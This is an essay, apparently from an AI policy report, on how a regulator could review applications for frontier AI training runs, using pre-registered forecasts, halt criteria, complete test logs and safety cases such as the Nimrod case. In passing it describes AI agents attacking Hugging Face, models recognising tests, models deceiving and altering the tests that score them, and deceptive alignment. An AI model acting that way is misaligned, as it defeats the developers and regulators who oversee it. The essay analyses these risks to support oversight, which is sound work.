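*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or procedures. A performance-based rule sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, in most versions, follow it. For the invented application, a technology-based rule might forbid any internet connection during training, a performance-based rule might set a maximum score on a hacking test, and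 a management-based rule might require the developer to work out how its model could escape and plan what to do about it.

A government can regulate results if it can measure them easily, and it can prescribe a method if firms are alike and keep using the same technology. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for requiring plans where neither condition holds. For example, meat inspectors could not see or smell microbes, and laboratory results sometimes came back after the meat had to be shipped. US regulators therefore told each plant to find the points in its own process where contamination could occur, set a limit for each and keep records.

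Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. Regulators can't control catastrophic risk by counting catastrophes, and developers change their methods within months. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) call fixed barriers unrealistic for AI and prefer management-based rules. The Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025) gives the variety of AI as a reason for this view.

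Rules that prescribe safeguards and rules that set outcomes each have advantages when the hazard is poorly understood. An inspector can check a prescribed safeguard without knowing exactly what it will have to stop. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company concluded after its agents attacked Hugging Face that the responsible course was to train frontier models without live internet access. A regulator could require the same of every developer. But a firm that has installed the required safeguard has little reason to look for weaknesses in it, and the rule may outlast the technology it was written for. An outcome rule still applies when methods change, and it covers hazards whose causes nobody has worked out, provided that someone can measure the outcome.

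Requiring a plan leaves the search for hazards to the people who know most about them. But as Coglianese and Lazer point out, a firm may see no benefit in listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to spot, particularly if it would be expensive to fix.

A duty to fix whatever the search turns up can even discourage the search. In one of their examples, a firm has a 10% chance of discovering a change that saves it $1 million, and a 10% chance of discovering one that benefits only the public, costs $2 million and becomes compulsory once known. The expected value of looking is

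0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000,

so the firm would rather not look. An AI developer that suspects its monitoring is too slow is in a similar position, because a thorough test might oblige it to delay the run. The regulator therefore has to specify a minimum amount of looking as well as requiring the developer to act on the results.

Requiring only a plan can work when the changes it identifies save the company money. Massachusetts makes firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals write plans for using less, but doesn't make them follow the plans. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. AI safeguards are less likely to save the developer money. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to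 preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards.

The best evidence on required plans comes from the same kind of law. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared manufacturing plants in the 14 US states that adopted such rules in the 1990s with plants in states that did not. Among just over 31,000 plants, those subject to the rules reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. The advantage seems to have faded, and was undetectable after roughly six years. Perhaps plants made the cheap improvements first, or perhaps the planning became routine.

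*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also finds strong evidence that pollution-prevention programmes affected releases. But plants report their own releases, and according to the same paper, closer monitoring can push the reported figures up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that these strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to serve as the mainstay of environmental protection. A temporary improvement in average pollution is also weak evidence that a similar approach would prevent a single disaster.

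Regulators need the skill to judge a plan as well as the power to demand one. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could generally judge only whether a plant followed its plan, and two of the department's largest offices expected to need up to five more years to review the plans themselves. An AI regulator could examine every plan before the training run because it would have far fewer to read. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas US rules on chemical accidents cover more than 25,000 sites. Coglianese and Lazer consider early involvement most useful when it is hard to say in advance what makes a plan acceptable and when firms might treat planning as a paper exercise, and both conditions apply to AI.

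Some developers already write documents of this sort. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Approval regulation would let an official refuse such a document.

A regulator can also combine the three kinds of rule. The Department of Agriculture backs its required plans with limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. For the invented run, the regulator could prescribe isolation from the internet and set a limit on cyber capability. It could require a plan for addressing deception and for monitoring, because nobody yet knows the right method or has a good measure of success in those areas.

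### When a threshold stops tracking the risk

An outcome rule for AI usually has to rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the danger. Legislators have chosen the number of operations in a training run, which becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, the law would still exempt a run just below a threshold of 10^26 operations, even though the resulting model would have taken nearly 9 × 10^26 when the threshold was set.

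Developers can also add capability in ways that the threshold doesn't count. They can let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, or build it into software that runs many copies at once. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a proposal to limit the size of training runs, lists such improvements among its unsolved problems. In the discussion below it, one critic warns that sudden algorithmic progress could let a laboratory do the same work with 10 to 100 times less computation, and that the laboratory would have a strong commercial reason to continue. A threshold can even speed up such progress, because it makes efficient methods more valuable to a developer that wants to stay below it.

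OpenAI has suggested a different proxy. In November 2026 it proposed industry-wide limits on capability, based on perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next pieces of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N),

and a lower figure means better prediction. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. This follows what the model has learned more closely than a count of operations does, but it has some of the same faults. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders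 also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

A regulator can still use a proxy to decide who has to apply, because an error in that decision leads to an unnecessary filing or a missed one. The regulator can add other triggers to reduce the number of missed filings. A proxy is much weaker evidence that an applicant's model is safe.

### Predictions and pass marks

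Before the run, the applicant should submit its tests to the regulator, along with their settings, the results it expects and the results that would count as a pass. Medical researchers adopted this practice, called pre-registration, because when a trial measures many outcomes, one will often look good by chance.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials from around the time of the change. The trials tested drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, and one US government institute funded them all. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published later. The researchers in the later trials had registered their main outcome in advance. Twelve of those trials found a significant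 benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome, which the researchers could have presented as the main result if they hadn't registered.

Registration may not explain all of the fall from 57% to 8%. Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods and did not randomly assign trials to register or not. Ordinary treatment had also improved, which left new drugs less room to do better, and researchers may have moved on to harder questions. Data on 55 trials from one funder aren't enough to separate these causes.

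Pre-registration stops the invented applicant from changing a pass mark or swapping a test after seeing the result, but the applicant can still register easy tests or try the tests privately first. It could also make a prediction that can't be wrong, such as that its model will solve "between 0 and 40" of 40 hacking tasks. The regulator can discourage such predictions by asking for probabilities. If the applicant makes 20 forecasts at 95% confidence, about one should be wrong. If errors were independent, five or more would happen by luck only about once in 400 cases. They won't be entirely independent, since one surprise about a model may make several forecasts wrong, but that many errors would still be a reason to trust the next application less.

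Tests fixed in advance also miss failures that nobody expected. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations. A developer should be able to add tests to its filing later, as long as it marks which ones it registered beforehand and still reports their results.

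### Halt criteria

A halt criterion is an observation, fixed in advance, that obliges the developer to stop the training run. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies already set conditions for halting development if their safeguards prove insufficient. The company decides what counts as insufficient, but OpenAI has since adopted a more precise rule. It halts a process that sets off a security alert unless its teams can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

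That wording is hard to evade because uncertainty leads to a halt. Staff could still dismiss alerts as false too readily, especially if they see many and each halt is expensive. They should have to record the reason for every dismissal so that a reviewer can check a sample. A developer could also choose a warning sign that almost never appears, and a fast attack could be over within the 30 minutes. The regulator therefore has to ask how often each criterion would have been met in earlier runs, and how much harm a model could do before the halt.

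### A log of every test

The developer should submit a complete log of every test run on the new model and its predecessors, including failed and abandoned tests, with the settings and the reason for discarding any result. The log matters most when an applicant has run 20 tests and reported only the five lowest scores.

Antidepressant trials clearly show what a regulator gains from such a log. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the Food and Drug Administration's files on 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with the published literature. Companies had to register their trials with the agency and send it the results, so the files included trials that never reached a journal. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and researchers published all but one of them. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable.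 Of these, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a way that conveyed a positive result, and three were published as negative.

A doctor who read the journals would have seen positive results in 94% of the published trials, while the FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the agency's data. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the trials or journals had rejected them, but either way only someone with the complete set could see the problem. The study covered only drugs that the FDA had approved, so having the complete set did not make the agency refuse them, but it did allow the agency to take the failed trials into account.

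*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in AI. It studies Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. Because votes are noisy, two identical copies of a model can receive different scores, so a company with 27 attempts benefits from luck as well as from choosing the variant that voters like best.

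Shortly before the study appeared, the site's operator, LMArena, changed its policy after Meta listed an experimental Llama 4 variant that differed from the model it released. LMArena also added the released version, which ranked much lower. LMArena disputed much of the study and kept private testing, but it agreed to say more openly that companies may test several variants and to mark retired models more clearly. Even with both changes, readers can't tell how many variants a company tested to get a given score, and a regulator would need that number.

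A test log exposes selective reporting only if it is complete. The developer might leave an alarming test out of the log by describing it as debugging or asking a contractor to run it. Inspectors can compare the log with records of computer use, because a substantial test uses machine time that someone has to account for. But they are unlikely to catch an engineer who tries a few questions on a model before deciding which tests to log. The log also doesn't help if the developer avoids informative tests altogether, so it has to be combined with the required minimum of tests.

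### Raw data, objections and a signature

The 11 negative trials that appeared as positive show why a regulator needs the data as well as a list of tests. With the full transcripts, it can see that a model failed a hacking task because a tool crashed, or that the developer counted a partial success as a failure. It can also recalculate a score without the developer's favourable assumptions. But full transcripts don't make up for a badly chosen test. A developer can also hide the important transcripts among millions of others, so the regulator needs its own technical staff.

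The developer should also list the strongest objections to its own claims. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim or to doubt that the evidence supports it. If engineers have warned that the plan ignores partly trained versions of the model on other machines, the developer would have to say so, and could no longer narrow the plan's scope without drawing attention to what it left out. This requirement does little to reveal objections that nobody at the company has raised, and a developer may list weak objections that it can easily answer. Staff who disagree should therefore be able to add their own objections without their managers' approval. Reviewers would judge the developer's answers when they review the argument itself.

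Finally, a named person should answer for the filing's accuracy. In Massachusetts, a state-authorised planner must certify each toxic-chemical plan. An AI developer's signatory should certify that the filing is complete as well as true, and needs access to the logs and the authority to withhold the filing. Otherwise, the company could choose someone who knows nothing damaging. A signature makes it harder for everyone to claim later that someone else had checked, but an honest signatory can still certify a mistake that the whole company shares.

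None of these requirements prevents a developer from rewriting its text until a reviewer is satisfied. The regulator can make rewriting less useful by requiring a new record to support each new promise. For example, a developer that adds a promise to respond to alarms within ten minutes would have to attach the staff rota and the results of a drill.

### Three existing templates

OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement-learning runs on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The developer cleans its training data, penalises models that exploit the scoring, attacks its own containment to find gaps, and keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents do. It also tracks evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell it is being tested, and sets levels that block further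 progress. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doesn't claim they are yet as rigorous as aviation's. By November it had introduced them internally and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

The Certified Safe scheme, proposed in 2024, adapts the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A regulator first authorises training based on the model's details, a timeline, estimates of how its capabilities will grow, and verified security measures. During training, the regulator sets the requirements for deployment one by one, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each. After training, the developer carries out the experiments, and the regulator checks the results and issues a card stating how the model may be used.

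*Rolling Thresholds* proposes a single calendar for all frontier developers. They submit plans that state how they expect their models to behave and their criteria for halting, and on 1 January the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run. The regulator treats all models submitted by 30 June as arriving together, tests them, and approves those that pass on 31 December. A developer that finishes in February gains nothing over one that finishes in June, so it has less reason to cut corners. If no model passes, the regulator delays the next increase.

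| | OpenAI's guidelines | Certified Safe | *Rolling Thresholds* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions and pass marks | Blocking levels for evaluation awareness; no reported forecasts | Capability estimates before training; requirements set during it | Expected behaviour before training; the regulator's tests afterwards |
| Halt criteria | Automatic pause after a priority alert | None specified | Required in the plan |
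| Log of every test | Tamper-proof records of agents' activity | Results of the agreed experiments | None specified |
| Raw data | The company keeps the transcripts | The regulator verifies the experiments | The regulator tests the model itself |
| Known objections | The company attacks its own containment | None specified, but protection for whistleblowers | Outsiders, including rivals, try to show unsafe behaviour |
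| Named person | Someone on call for alerts | None specified | None specified |
| Who can refuse | Nobody outside the company | The regulator, before training and before deployment | The regulator, before commercial release |

OpenAI's guidelines are the most detailed about what happens inside a training run, but they don't cover internal or external deployment, and the company applies them to itself. Certified Safe gives the regulator the earliest power to refuse, but it lets the applicant help decide the deployment tests when it can see how the partly trained model performs. The applicant can then steer the regulator towards tests the model is likely to pass. Fixing at least a core set of these tests before training would help.

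*Rolling Thresholds* has the best rule on timing and the only rule that enlists competitors to find faults. A rival that has already fixed a fault in its own model has the knowledge and a commercial reason to find it in others, though it also has a reason to exaggerate. But the proposal requires developers to submit plans without saying that the regulator may reject a poor one and, as it acknowledges, it doesn't directly regulate dangerous behaviour during training. It would also exempt models two or three generations behind the frontier from oversight, relying on the same proxy that better algorithms make less reliable. None of the three proposals requires a complete log of tests or a person accountable for it.

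### Whether to publish the criteria

In June 2026, after the White House began to limit releases of frontier models, Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, complained in *What Should Be Done* that nobody, not even the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. He argues that officials will refuse every request until they have a standard. It was also unclear whether any standard would be public, because the government's testing programme was classified. Delay is expensive, since developers recover a large part of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up.

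Secret criteria also make the public less safe in one respect, because a developer that wants to improve its safeguards doesn't know which ones the regulator finds inadequate. A refused applicant can't tell whether officials applied the same standard to its rivals.

A developer can tailor its plan to a published standard and rehearse by having an AI model review drafts against it. Publishing test questions is worse. A developer wants a low score on a test of dangerous capability, and if it knows the test's 40 hacking tasks, it can train its model to fail those 40 while leaving the underlying skill intact. Detailed guidance can also discourage firms from looking for better methods. Coglianese and Lazer found this drawback in food regulation, where agencies issued general binding rules with more specific, non-binding guides that firms might come to treat as binding.

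OpenAI favours public standards that could define what counts as high-quality evidence and how rigorous safeguards must be, according to a proposal quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the company said such standards would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements. A regulator could adopt the definitions and still require licences or approval.

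The two sides are partly arguing about different things, so a compromise is possible. The regulator can publish the hazards it cares about, the kinds of test, the settings, the pass marks and its reasons for past decisions, while keeping the actual test tasks secret. Learner drivers, similarly, know which skills the examiner will assess and how many faults are allowed, but not the route. *Rolling Thresholds* also suggests that some of the regulator's tests might be secret.

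The regulator could also publish practice tasks of the same difficulty. If a model solved five of 40 practice tasks and then 20 of 40 undisclosed ones, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the regulator would have reason to suspect that the developer had trained the model to fail the practice tasks.

Undisclosed tests give officials room for arbitrary decisions, which was part of Ball's complaint. To limit this, the regulator could deposit a sealed copy of the tests with a court before the application arrives, and show them to the applicant after the decision. An applicant that failed because of a faulty task could then prove it. The regulator would have to retire the disclosed tasks and write new ones, which is expensive but affordable with so few applicants. A developer still couldn't be sure of passing, but it would know what to work on.

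### A filing for the invented run

Under such rules, the applicant's filing could fit on one page, with the data attached. All the figures are invented.

1. Scope: The filing covers a reinforcement-learning run above 10^27 operations, every saved version of the model on any machine, and all use by staff. Public release needs a new filing.
2. Cyber capability: We give a 95% probability that no saved version will solve more than 12 of 40 registered hacking tasks, with full tools and ten attempts at each. We expect the best version to solve seven. The regulator may substitute undisclosed tasks of equal difficulty. Nineteen further forecasts are attached.
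3. Deception: We have lodged all training tasks and scoring procedures. Each week, reviewers outside the training team will read 2,000 randomly chosen attempts that received a reward. We expect fewer than 10 to contain deception, and more than 20 is a failure.
4. Containment: No machine that runs the model has a live internet connection. An inspector whom the regulator chose attacked the barriers and found two faults. Her report and the records of our repairs are attached.
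5. Monitoring: In 200 staged attempts at harm, we expect to stop the run within ten minutes at least 190 times. Fewer than 180 is a failure. The staff rota and the results of the last drill are attached.
6. Halt criteria: We will stop the run if we record a failure under items 2, 3 or 5, if the model reaches any outside system, or if we cannot show within ten minutes that an alert is false. We will restart only with the regulator's consent.
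7. Tests so far: The log contains all 20 cyber tests of our previous model, including the 15 we would rather not have reported, with settings and full transcripts. We keep it in storage that nobody can edit, and inspectors may compare it with our records of computer use.
8. Known objections: The model may recognise our tests and behave differently. Reviewers may miss the same deception that the scoring misses. Our previous model may be a poor guide to a much larger run. Two engineers believe that ten minutes is too slow, and their statements, which we have not edited, are attached.
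9. Signature: The head of training has examined the log, has asked every team for unreported results, and certifies that the filing is accurate and complete. She will report any error to the regulator within 24 hours of learning of it.

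## Checking the safety argument

The invented filing contains forecasts, data and promises, but it does not explain why the run would be safe if the forecasts and data were accurate and the promises were kept. Developers often leave much of that reasoning unwritten, so a reviewer starts by writing it out.

### Taking an argument apart

A safety argument has a top claim, sub-claims that support it, evidence for the sub-claims, a step that links each piece of evidence to its claim, and assumptions. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of an insulin pump, with the top claim that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Hawkins defines each term in this claim. A design document specifies the pump, a guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from each hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. Each of the three sub-claims covers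 one hazard in the maker's log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The argument also assumes that the log is complete. If the pump could give patients an electric shock and the log omitted this hazard, a reviewer could correctly accept all three sub-claims and still approve a dangerous pump.

The step most often missing from a safety argument is the one that links the evidence to the claim, which the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the "warrant". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published AI template that places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. A low score on a hacking test supports that claim only if the test covers the attacks that matter and the model performed as well as it could. Once the developer writes down these conditions, a reviewer can dispute them.

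Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Each claim, or "goal", goes in a rectangle, with arrows leading down to the claims that support it. A parallelogram between a claim and its supporting claims gives the strategy, such as taking each hazard in turn. Circles at the bottom refer to evidence, rounded boxes give definitions and other context, and ovals contain assumptions. A small diamond marks a claim that the author has not yet supported. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

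Hawkins also separates arguments about risk from arguments about confidence. In the invented plan, the speed at which staff can stop the run belongs to the risk argument, because it affects whether harm occurs. The qualifications of the inspector who tested the barriers belong to the confidence argument, because they are a reason to trust the evidence. When an author mixes the two, a reader can get through pages about qualified staff and good procedures without noticing that the author has given no reason to think a particular hazard is under control.

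### The claim that training will not reward deception

The applicant supports this claim with its lodged training tasks and its weekly reading of 2,000 rewarded attempts. A tree for the claim would need at least four sub-claims:

1. The scoring seldom gives a deceptive attempt a higher score than an honest one.
2. The weekly readers recognise most of the deception in their sample.
3. If deception becomes more common, the applicant will stop the run before the model learns much from it.
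4. The few deceptive attempts that still earn a reward will not make the model deceptive in general.

The lodged tasks are evidence for the first sub-claim and the halt criterion supports the third, but the applicant has offered nothing for the second or fourth. The top claim also allows no exceptions, yet the applicant expects up to ten deceptive attempts, or 0.5%, in each sample. If the run rewards 50 million attempts, that rate would mean up to 250,000 rewarded deceptions. The applicant should instead claim that rewarded deception will be rare, but this would make the fourth sub-claim, which is unsupported, essential to the argument.

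The reviewer can now look for defeaters. Hawkins distinguishes rebutting challenges, which are evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting ones, which weaken the link between a claim and its support. A transcript in which the previous model faked a result and earned full marks would rebut the absolute claim. Learning that readers spend 30 seconds on each transcript would undercut the second sub-claim. That sub-claim might still be true, but the applicant would not have shown it.

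| Defeater | What it attacks | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant counts only false statements as deception, so a model may hide a failure | The meaning of the claim | A definition with borderline cases, and how often two readers working separately agree |
| The model can earn full marks by altering the test that scores it | Sub-claim 1 | Results from a team that tried to cheat on every type of task |
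| The applicant adds new tasks during the run | Sub-claim 1 | A dated record of changes, with the same attempts to cheat on each new task |
| Readers miss the same deception as the scoring | Sub-claim 2 | The share of known deceptive attempts that readers find when someone mixes them into the sample |
| Deception is concentrated in a rare type of task | Sub-claim 2 | A separate sample for each type |
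| Staff explain away bad weeks | Sub-claim 3 | Records of what staff did when earlier runs produced similar warnings |
| A little rewarded deception teaches a general habit | Sub-claim 4 | Small models trained with known amounts of it, then tested on unrelated tasks |
| The model was already deceptive when the run began | The link from the claim to safety | Tests of the starting model |

Some of this evidence could change what the applicant's figures mean. If readers find only eight of 20 known deceptive attempts, they probably find about 40% of the real ones. Finding ten in a week would then suggest that the sample contained about 25, which is above the applicant's own limit of 20. Deception on the rare type of task is harder to catch. Suppose that type makes up one rewarded attempt in 1,000, and the model deceives in half of those attempts. This would add only about one case to each weekly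 sample, so the applicant could meet its limit throughout the run while the model learned that deception works on that type of task.

The last defeater in the table does not refute the claim but makes it less useful, because a model can also learn deception from the human writing it was trained on. The hazards in Feakins and colleagues' own sample argument include deceptive alignment, which usually means that a model behaves well during training while holding goals its developers would reject. Feakins and colleagues look for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, so the rewards in a single run would be only part of their case. They also point out that Hilton and colleagues list how far current training encourages deceptive behaviour among the open problems in AI safety cases. The applicant is claiming to have settled this question for its own run.

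More broadly, Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases rely too much on a finished model's failure to misbehave in tests. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. By that standard, removing tasks that reward cheating should count for more than a clean weekly sample. The comparison is limited because nobody can calculate a model's behavior from a list of training tasks the way engineers can calculate the load on a wing. The paper's example argument also takes its evidence from published research rather than results for one particular system, so it is a better guide to how to structure a safety case than to how much evidence is enough.

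### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was that fuel overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The crew could not reach the area where the fire began, and it had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

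The Nimrod had a safety case, as regulations had required since 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out its first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence company, was the independent adviser. The safety case presented the aircraft as safe. According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, nearly everyone involved assumed that it was "safe anyway" because Nimrods had flown successfully for 30 years.

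BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. The fire hazard from the hot-air duct, H73, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision, and it signed off the reports without reading them carefully. QinetiQ also signed, although its staff had not read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

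The project team then graded the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader, Baber, later said the team had rated such an explosion "improbable" and should have rated it higher.

Several simple checks could have exposed the problem:

- A reviewer could have counted the open hazards. Even a random selection of five would have included at least one open hazard with a probability of 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%.
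- Someone could have started from the worst accident, a fire in the air, and followed the argument down to its evidence. For H73 there was no proper assessment to find.
- An inspector could have looked at the bay or its drawings. The duct ran close to fuel pipes at the bottom of the bay, according to a summary from SPE, the petroleum engineers' society.
- The team could have compared its grades with the maintenance history. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.
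- The authors could have asked the crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base. None of them had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew that it existed.
- The ministry could have asked each signatory which reports they had read.

A reviewer needs no hindsight to count open hazards or ask who has read a report, although some of these checks look easier now that everyone knows which bay to inspect. A reviewer who does the same count on the applicant's deception argument will find that two of its four sub-claims are unsupported.

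### Leveson's objection and the search for defeaters

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that better checking would be enough. In her slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she objects that people can always find an argument and evidence that a system is safe, whether or not it is. She attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and interpret evidence in ways that favour a conclusion one already has in mind. An engineer whose job is to show that a run is safe will look for reassuring results.

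The reader may have the same bias. In a 2014 exchange on a system-safety mailing list, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people presenting it. Ladkin (2014) replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from this bias. One possible answer is that those engineers mostly check designs against detailed rules, which leave less room for a persuasive author, but AI has few such rules.

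Leveson exaggerates when she says that the Nimrod investigation primarily blamed the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave, who led the investigation, listed the outsourced safety case as one of seven factors and calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. But he shares her worry about bias. He complained that military safety cases were often self-fulfilling prophecies, and he proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of assuming safety. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues cite, similarly thinks that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

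Leveson's method starts from the ways a system could break its safety limits. She reports that an analysis using it on a new US missile-defence system found so many routes to an accidental launch that testing and deployment stopped for six months. This is her account of her own method, but a team trying to prove the system safe would have had little reason to look for those routes.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, keeps the safety argument but requires a recorded search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. In a similar routine set out by Hawkins, the author writes one layer of claims, then looks for challenges and deals with them before starting the next. Each claim is only a proposal until this is done. An independent reviewer then examines the result, and the author revisits it when the system or its use changes. Under this routine, the applicant would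 have asked whether its readers can recognise deception before basing a halt criterion on their counts.

There is little evidence that the search makes systems safer. Hawkins illustrates the method on a simplified pump and does not compare it with another. Research on safety cases in general adds little. According to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins), the main study of whether safety cases are effective relied on published literature and interviews, and the successes it reported were little more than detailed anecdotes. Few companies would pay to assess the same system twice so that researchers could compare methods. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether notation affects an argument's structure, not on whether reviewers find more of its faults.

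A regulator could test its reviewers more cheaply by planting faults in practice plans. Suppose it plants ten faults in a plan, and the reviewers find six of the planted faults and nine genuine ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the plan contained about 15 genuine faults, and the reviewers missed about six of them. The regulator could also give the same plan to two groups and ask only one to search for defeaters, to see whether the search helps. The results might overstate how well both groups find genuine faults, because people can plant only faults they have thought of.

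The regulator can also ask what the developer changed as a result of its search for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong. If the developer recorded 60 defeaters and none of them led to a new test, a weaker claim or a change to the run, it probably wrote the list after it had made up its mind.

Clymer and colleagues, who wrote an early paper on AI safety cases, briefly suggest reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case, so that someone has to argue that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues object that the inventors of the risk case meant it to replace the safety case, and that authorities including the Ministry of Defence have rejected it. These objections are reasons to use the term carefully, but they do not show that a second document, written to oppose the first, would be no help to a reviewer.

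### Fallacies to look for

Reviewers can look for some faults by name. Among the research on reviewing safety cases, Habli and colleagues list a 2006 work by Greenwell on known fallacies. Haddon-Cave repeats seven traps described by Tim Kelly, who did much to develop GSN. In the invented application, a reviewer might find the following:

- The applicant treats its own list as complete. Cassano and Maibaum, in *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, question the step from "all identified system hazards" being under control to the system being safe. It fails if there is a hazard that nobody identified.
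- It argues in a circle, trusting the model because monitoring found nothing and trusting the monitoring because the model seems honest.
- It changes the meaning of a word. "Deception" covers any attempt to mislead in the top claim but only false statements in the weekly count.
- It reasons from the parts to the whole. Each machine is secure, so the applicant concludes that the network is secure, although nobody has tested the connections.
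- It relies on a short record of success. Even if 45% of such runs went badly wrong, a developer would still have about a 5% chance of completing five without trouble.
- It makes excuses for bad results, which Kelly calls an "apologetic" safety case. Staff took 14 minutes to stop a staged attack, but the applicant explains that they were tired.
- It substitutes volume for reasoning. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and Kelly warns that elaborate diagrams make both authors and readers overconfident.

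An argument that contains a fallacy does not support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Reviewers who use the checklist also won't catch a developer that reasons correctly from a false test result.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the applicant's four claims. If the claims are independent, the probability that all four are true is

0.95^4 ≈ 0.81,

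or 81%. The reviewer doesn't need to assume independence to set a lower limit. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed 4 × 5% = 20%, and all four hold with a probability of at least 80%. At best, the claims stand or fall together and the probability is 95%.

A longer argument requires more confidence in each claim to reach the same overall confidence. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of 20 independent claims, the chance that all are true is only 36%. To guarantee at least 99% confidence that four claims are all true, without assuming independence, the reviewer would need 99.75% confidence in each.

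These limits apply only if each 95% already allows for the other claims being false. An inspector who is 95% confident in the barriers assuming the cyber forecast is right should be less confident given the chance that it is wrong.

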